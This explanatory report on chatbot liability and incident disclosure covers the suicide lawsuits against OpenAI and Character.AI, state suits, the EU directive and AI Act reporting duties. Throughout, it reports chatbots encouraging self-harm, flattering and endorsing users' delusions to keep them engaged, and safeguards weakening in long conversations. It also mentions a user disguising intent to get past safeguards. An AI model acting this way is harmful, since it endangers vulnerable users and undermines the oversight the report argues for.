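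In the filing, OpenAI also blames Adam's own conduct, including "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" (quoted in Futurism). Its lawyers say he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. They also say he broke the terms of use. According to Gizmodo, those terms required parental permission and prohibited use for self-harm and attempts to bypass safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

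None of these arguments relies on the harmful replies having occurred by chance. OpenAI's case depends on the claim that the model ordinarily refers people to help, and that the user created an unusual context by trying to get around its safeguards. For the family's case to hold, the model must tend to give harmful replies to a distressed teenager who makes no special effort to get them.

The 100 referrals don't show which account is right unless we also know how often a referral was needed. The Raines say that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If there were about 100 referrals and each was a reply to a flagged message, roughly 270 flagged messages got no referral, though some may not have needed one. A better test would replay the conversations with the disguised messages rewritten as plain statements of intent. A sharp fall in the harm rate would support OpenAI,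 and a rate that stayed high would support the family.

*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI also attributes the harm partly to the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". This is hard to reconcile with the argument that Adam hid his intentions, although he may have hidden more from the chatbot than from people, or the reverse at different times. In California, the injured person's own fault can reduce the damages without defeating the claim, and misuse is a full defence only if the company couldn't have foreseen it. The terms of use probably help OpenAI less, because under the Restatement a seller of a new product can't use a disclaimer to escape liability for injuring someone.

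Classifying a failure also doesn't prove that it caused the harm. Even if a model encouraged self-harm in 90% of replays, a jury might find that a particular user would have died anyway. The Raines have to show that the defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

### Why a known decline weakens a plea of accident

Most of these claims depend on what the company could foresee. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

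Courts generally ask whether a company could foresee the kind of harm that occurred, even if it could not foresee who would be harmed or when. Random failures may be foreseeable in this sense, because a company that expects 3,000 harmful replies a day knows that somebody will receive them. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care and that no practical design would have prevented the remaining failures.

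That argument is harder to make when the failure is drift. A company that knows about drift knows which circumstances raise the harm rate, and long conversations are an ordinary way to use a chatbot. If it knows that its chatbot often endorses dangerous beliefs by the sixtieth turn, and allows sixty turns anyway, it can't reasonably call one of those endorsements an accident.

Under California's strict liability rules, a company must warn about dangers that were known or knowable when it distributed the product. The Raines' case therefore depends partly on when OpenAI knew, or could have known, about the weakness in long conversations. OpenAI published its admission four months after Adam Raine died, and wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time" without saying when. The Raines can cite Microsoft's February 2023 statement about long Bing sessions as evidence that some decline was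 knowable. That statement concerned confusion and tone, not suicide, so the parties can still dispute whether the danger to suicidal users was knowable.

For later incidents, OpenAI can hardly say it didn't know about the weakness. One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, eight months after the admission. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into dark philosophical discussions and didn't end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. OpenAI may answer that its newer models no longer had the weakness, and the dispute would then be about measured harm rates.

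Companies may worry that improving a chatbot amounts to admitting the old one was defective. California doesn't allow juries to treat a later repair as proof of negligence, but it does allow such evidence in strict liability cases. The Raines claim both, so the jury might hear about OpenAI's later safeguards for the strict liability claim but have to ignore them when deciding negligence.

In four of the suits, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the families claim more than foreseeable harm and rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Evidence of a disposition would not be enough to prove this claim, because a model can have a stable tendency that nobody at the company wanted. The families would need evidence of what people at OpenAI knew and intended.

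### Product, service or speech

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of twelve suits in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and paused challenges to the complaints until a judge had been assigned to the whole group. By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They include claims about delusions as well as suicide. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes a case in which the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother and then himself.

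A central question in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If the courts agree, the families would have to prove negligence, and the cause of a harmful reply would matter more. A jury could find that a rare failure happened despite reasonable care, but would be less likely to reach that conclusion about a tendency the company had measured and left in place.

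Early rulings give only limited guidance. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California Superior Court judge tentatively ruled that it was enough, at that stage, for the plaintiffs to allege that the Uber app was a product. She also noted that trial courts' written rulings set no precedent.

The most important chatbot ruling so far came in a federal case in Florida. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and she accepted the app as a product only for claims about its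 defects, not about the ideas expressed in it. The headline therefore slightly overstates her ruling. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not produce a final answer.

Conway's distinction between ideas and app design favours plaintiffs who can show a disposition. A complaint about one terrible reply is largely about what the reply said, so it resembles a claim about ideas. But a complaint that training rewarded agreement, and that the model therefore endorses frightening beliefs in hundreds of different conversations, is about how the company built the app. Replay evidence could help a plaintiff answer the free speech defence as well as prove the defect.

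OpenAI came closer to blaming chance in a defamation case, after ChatGPT falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of fraud. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, the company suggested that its outputs can never really count as statements of fact because they are "probabilistic". A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, but for several reasons, including that the company had warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the statement didn't believe it. The argument has little force in a case about self-harm, because encouragement can injure someone whether or not it states a fact.

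### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share counsel and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June on similar grounds, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims.

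The main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged.

The cause of a harmful reply matters less to a charge of misleading the public than to a charge of manipulation. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers and knows that 5% of its replies to suicidal teenagers are harmful, the advertisement is misleading whether those replies come from chance, drift or a disposition. The states would have to prove what OpenAI claimed and what was true. For manipulation, the cause matters because a tendency to flatter might keep people engaged, but random failures wouldn't.

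### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, even when the software runs on the company's own servers, which settles for the EU one of the questions in the California cases. The directive also has a single test for defects. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a court needn't decide whether a harmful reply came from manufacturing, design or a missing warning.

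The directive makes a defect easier to prove. Once an injured person has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. For a chatbot, this could include the stored context, the model version and the results of any replays. If the company doesn't comply, the court will presume that the product was defective.

The court will also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A chatbot that tells a student to die while he is doing homework would probably qualify, and he wouldn't have to show whether the cause was chance or a disposition. Agreement with a delusion is less obviously a malfunction, since users often want agreeable replies. Another rule may help in such cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show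 that a defect is likely, and the court will presume it. The same rule can apply to whether the defect caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with replays that show a low harm rate.

It is uncertain whether the directive covers harmful advice from a chatbot, a question similar to the American dispute about speech. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though advice in its health column had injured a reader. A company could argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is likewise just bad advice. The counterargument is that a chatbot generates its advice rather than printing what it is given, as a newspaper does, so a tendency to generate dangerous advice is a fault in the software.

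The starting date may cause disputes too, because companies update chatbots constantly. A new model released after 9 December should fall under the new rules, while an old model that stays in use may remain under the old ones. Companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can restrict this defence. It is unlikely to work for drift, because Microsoft and OpenAI have both described drift in public.

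## What must a developer disclose, and to whom?

A court can order a company to hand over its logs, but only after somebody has sued. Several newer laws require AI developers to report some incidents without a lawsuit. As of December 2026, few of these reporting requirements cover harm done through conversation, and none requires a developer to disclose a harm rate.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Must it explain the cause? | Does it reach harm done through conversation? |
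| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority or the EU's AI Office | It must link the system to the harm, then investigate | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most powerful models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Not expressly | Yes, if the harm is serious |
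| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same incidents as Article 55 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The same authorities | Yes | Yes, if the harm is serious |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | No | Almost never |
| California, SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, and safety protocols | Yearly from July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention | No | Yes, but it doesn't count harmful replies |
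| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 | New York State | No | Almost never |
| New York, AI companion law | Nothing | None | None | No | Yes, but without any reports |

### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

Both of the AI Act's reporting duties concern a "serious incident". The amended Act, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged could qualify, since an indirect link is enough. A psychosis that puts somebody in hospital could also qualify,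 because the definition does not limit "health" to physical health.

Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy would probably not qualify as a serious incident, because nobody came to serious harm. The European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance that the Act does not define "incident" or require reports of ordinary incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes events that could have caused harm. The choice of definition affects estimates of harm rates. If one harmful reply in a thousand leads to a serious injury, a register of serious injuries will omit the other 999.

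Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Their providers must report an incident as soon as they establish that the system caused it or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in the table. They can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, they must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Most providers report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. But since the amendments of July 2026, a company that developed both the model and the product generally reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models. This would include OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for Gemini.

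Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until then, Article 73 probably has little practical effect.

Even after 2027, the EU AI Act's incident-reporting requirement will not cover most chatbot incidents. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes grading students, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits, but not companionship or general conversation. The list also includes emotion recognition, defined as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. That definition might cover a chatbot designed to detect despair in a user's voice, but it does not cover one that detects despair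 in typed words.

Article 55 is more relevant to ordinary chatbots, because it depends on the model and not on how people use it. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026.

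Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the duty may never have taken effect for the model that produced most of the messages in the donated logs. This is less certain because a regulator could argue that a later update to GPT-4o amounted to a new model.

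### The voluntary European code

The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents applies only to Article 73. For Article 55, developers can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The code comes closest to requiring a developer to explain why an incident happened. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories must report: the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must update the report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final version within 60 days of its resolution. They must also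 look for incidents in press coverage, research papers and incident databases, and give users a way to report them.

A root cause analysis could show whether a harmful reply was a random failure, drift or a disposition, but only if the developer runs the right tests. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) found in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU, in a late draft of the code, had not described how to conduct the analysis or what information to base it on. With no standard for the analysis, a company could enter "random model error" as the root cause without replaying the conversation.

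The public would not see that entry. The Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets, cover reports to the AI Office. The Office must publish its decisions on breaches of the Act and on commitments it makes binding, but not the incident reports.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. As passed, it defines a critical safety incident mainly in terms of catastrophes, such as a model that helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or escapes its developer's control with deadly results. One user's suicide after months of conversation would almost never count. A developer's incident report must include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January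 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline but also focuses on catastrophes.

SB 243, another California law in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It is debatable whether this includes general assistants such as ChatGPT. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, publish its details, and refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made.

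The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it rises both when a chatbot becomes more careful and when more people in crisis use it. If ChatGPT falls under the law, a yearly report would have counted the more than 100 referrals that OpenAI says Adam Raine received, but not the replies his parents are suing over.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California requires a similar reminder for users the operator knows to be minors. These reminders are the closest either state comes to a rule about long conversations, but they don't include a warning that safeguards can weaken. They may also come late. Someone who sends one message a minute will have read 180 replies after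 three hours, but in Salmani and Lewis's experiment, about 70% of the decline had occurred by the sixth reply.

### What the attorneys general demanded

On 9 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic, Character Technologies and xAI (Friedman, 2025). They listed deaths, hospital admissions for psychosis and other harms that reports had linked to chatbots (Attorneys General, 2025). They also made 16 demands and asked each company to commit to them by 16 January 2026.

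Several demands go well beyond the reporting laws. The companies were to log incidents and corrective measures publicly and publish a timetable for responding, such as within 24 hours for high-risk outputs. When they detected sycophantic or delusional outputs, they were to publish the specific changes they had made to training data, fine-tuning and evaluations. They were to notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" of exposure to such potentially harmful outputs. Outside auditors would examine the models, and academics and civil society groups could test them before release and publish their findings without the company's approval. A company that could not stop dangerous outputs was to recall the product.

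The attorneys general defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including any in which the chatbot presents itself as human-like. That covers every factual mistake. The notice requirement applies only to potentially harmful outputs, but a company would still have to decide whether a wrong date in a history essay qualifies. A definition based on whether the chatbot endorses a user's false and dangerous belief would fit the incidents in the letter much better.

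The letter's 16 demands address dispositions better than drift. In August 2025, three former US consumer protection officials published a list of questions for AI companies in Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025). Many of the demands, including those about notifying users and disclosing training changes, closely follow these questions. The officials also asked whether companies had compared short sessions with long ones and whether stored memory made harmful replies more frequent, but none of the demands mentions conversation length or memory.

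In their letter, which isn't a law, the attorneys general wrote that companies without adequate safeguards "may violate" existing state laws. A court would have to decide whether they do. The attorneys general asked for replies by email, so outsiders can't easily check which companies agreed to what. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published more test results on self-harm and long conversations, but these aren't incident logs, and individual users can't learn from them what they were exposed to. At least five of the signatories later sued OpenAI.

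### What each classification would require

Neither the laws nor the letter sets out separate disclosures for random failures, drift and dispositions, but the tests for each suggest which disclosures would be useful.

| Classification | What the developer would disclose | Who would receive it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random failure | The estimated harm rate, how the developer measured it, and the expected number of similar replies | The person harmed, the regulator and a public register | Proposal |
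| Drift | The harm rate at several conversation lengths, and a warning | All users and the regulator | Proposal. New York and California require only reminders that the chatbot isn't human |
| Disposition | The contexts and versions affected, the training cause, and proof of repair | Everyone exposed, the regulator and a public register | Proposal. The attorneys general demanded user notice and details of training changes |
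| Any of these, after a serious incident | An incident report with a root cause analysis | The AI Office | EU law requires the report, and the voluntary code the analysis |

A developer that blames chance should publish enough for others to judge the claim. This includes the number of replays, how many produced harmful replies, the model version and settings, how it marked replies as harmful, and how often similar contexts occur. If 30,000 replays produce no harmful reply, the harm rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. But if users create two million similar contexts a month, there could still be up to 200 harmful replies a month. The person who received the original reply may care most about the rate, and a regulator about the monthly total.

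For drift, a developer could publish the harm rate for the same message at the start of a conversation and after 10, 50 and 200 turns, with separate results for subjects such as self-harm and delusions. A single figure such as "after 40 messages" would be misleading if the rate rises gradually. A warning should appear in the conversation before the rate has risen much and suggest something the user can do, such as checking an important claim with another person. Product liability law may already require a warning of this kind, as the Raine family argues. The developer would still have to reduce the drift, because no warning would be enough for a person who already trusts the chatbot more than her family.

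A disposition affects people who never complained, so the developer should notify more than the person in the incident report. The people exposed could be everyone who used the affected version or only those who received a harmful reply. Suppose that 0.1% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update received replies that agreed with them in seriously harmful ways, and that software searching users' conversations would find 90% of these cases but also flag 1% of the other users. If the company notified everyone flagged, it would send about 5.4 million individual notices, and only about one in twelve would go to someone who had received such a reply. A general notice to all users, with individual notices only where the evidence is strong, would cause less needless alarm. The company should also ask clinicians to help with the wording, because someone who believes that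 hidden forces are speaking to him through a chatbot could take an unexpected message from its maker as confirmation.

The developer should name the affected versions and dates in the notice, state which change in training it thinks was responsible, and explain how it tested this. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI gave the dates and a tentative cause, admitted that its release notes had lacked detail, and promised to explain the known limitations of future updates. It did not give harm rates for the two versions. These rates would have been the best evidence of a fix, provided they were measured in contexts not used in training. For example, if the old version's rate was 5%, a sample of 600 replies from the new version, none of them harmful, would indicate a rate below 0.5%.

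When an incident involves both drift and a disposition, the developer would have to disclose both sets of information. A developer that doesn't know the cause should say so and list the tests it has run.

### The records an outside investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues wrote their list of records for agents, but most of it also applies to chatbots. They group the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training and instructions), contextual factors (such as the user's request and the information available) and "cognitive errors" (such as overlooking an important input). They have no category for chance, but their list includes the temperature and the random seed, which an investigator needs to reproduce a sampled reply.

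They also separate what belongs in an incident report from more sensitive material that a company should keep and give to investigators on request. The table adapts their list to a chatbot and adds two items that an ordinary transcript leaves out, answers the user rejected and a dated copy of the chatbot's memory.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- | --- |
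| Exact model version behind each reply | Which weights to replay, and whether several incidents share a version | Incident report |
| Temperature and random seed | How much randomness sampling allowed | Incident report |
| Full conversation, with hidden entries, written reasoning and rejected answers | Where the harm rate began to rise, and whether other answers to the same message were harmless | Redacted in the report, complete on request |
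| System prompt in use on each date | Whether an edit raised the harm rate | Redacted in the report, complete on request |
| Stored memory at the time of each reply | What the model read from earlier conversations | On request |
| Results from filters and safety software | What the company's systems detected, and when | On request |
| Log of changes to training, instructions and filters | Which changes to test first | On request |
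| Access to the original model and its software | The harm rate itself | On request, under supervision |

Companies often delete records too soon for such an investigation. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a user's delusion grows over three months of conversation and leads to an arrest, a company that keeps records for 30 days will have deleted the first two months by then. Ezell and colleagues recommend a short default period that a company extends when an investigation needs it, and longer storage where serious incidents are more likely. A chatbot company could extend the period automatically when its software for detecting self-harm issues a warning.

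The European code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, states in a recital that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident, so developers need to record it in advance. The amended AI Act also lets the AI Office order the companies it supervises to retain data, but only data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act.

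### Objections to disclosure

Privacy is the most serious objection to disclosure, because people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Conversations kept for years may leak, and a neighbour may recognise the story in a published transcript even with the names removed. Restricting full transcripts to investigators reduces this risk. Redaction can make the evidence less reliable, however, because changing the details of a conversation also changes the context. An investigator can check for this by replaying both versions. If their harm rates are about the same, the redacted version can be published in place of the original.

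Companies also fear that their reports will help people sue them. Under the European code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. Even if it does, a claimant could use the facts in the report. Ezell and colleagues think that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting incidents thoroughly. Legislators could encourage companies to analyze incidents frankly by shielding their written analysis from use in court, while leaving the logs and test results available to injured people as evidence.

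People could also misuse a detailed report. If a company publishes the exact conversation that led its chatbot to explain a method of self-harm, others can copy it. The public needs to know the kind of context and the harm rate, but the company can share the exact wording with investigators only. Disclosing the affected versions, the number of replays or the number of users exposed carries much less of this risk.

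Finally, a deadline may push a developer to name a cause before it knows one. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy was not obvious even to OpenAI. A first report after 10 or 15 days can reasonably contain a harm rate, since replay takes hours or days. Finding the responsible part of the training may take longer because it may require training new models. The code's updates every four weeks leave time for this. Developers should mark early explanations as provisional and correct them where readers of the first version will see the correction.

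### The incentive to call a failure random

A developer that calls a harmful reply random needn't notify other users, name a version or retrain the model. The explanation also protects the developer's reputation, because a freak event seems like weak evidence about the product. Outsiders usually can't refute it without the weights and the full context. A company can make this claim sincerely if it replays only the last message ten times, sees nothing wrong and stops testing.

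Independent replay would take little work and make false claims risky for developers. Suppose a developer says that a harmful reply was a one-in-a-million event, but the true harm rate in that context is 5%. An outside investigator who replays the context 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one more harmful reply. If the true rate is 1%, the investigator needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance. A regulator wouldn't need to check every claim. If it checked one in five at random, a developer that had mislabelled ten incidents would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

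The investigator also has to replay similar conversations, and should choose them without telling the developer. Otherwise a company could truthfully report that its chatbot rarely gave harmful replies in one conversation about a neighbour poisoning the user, even if the chatbot often confirmed the same fear about doctors and colleagues.

Replay works as a check only if the investigator gets the original model and records. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before it alters the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The rule doesn't clearly cover an emergency rollback, and it won't apply to most chatbots. As a simple precaution, whenever a company creates a model version, system prompt or log, it could lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of it with an outside body. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and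 practically any change to the file changes the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the file's contents, but an investigator could use it years later to confirm that the company had supplied the same file.

Regulators would also need people who can run the tests. When the code appeared in July 2025, the experts who led the work on its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Ezell and colleagues also list a shortage of technical expertise as an obstacle to investigating incidents. A regulator without that expertise could hire independent auditors, as the amended Act allows the AI Office to do, but the developer should not choose them.
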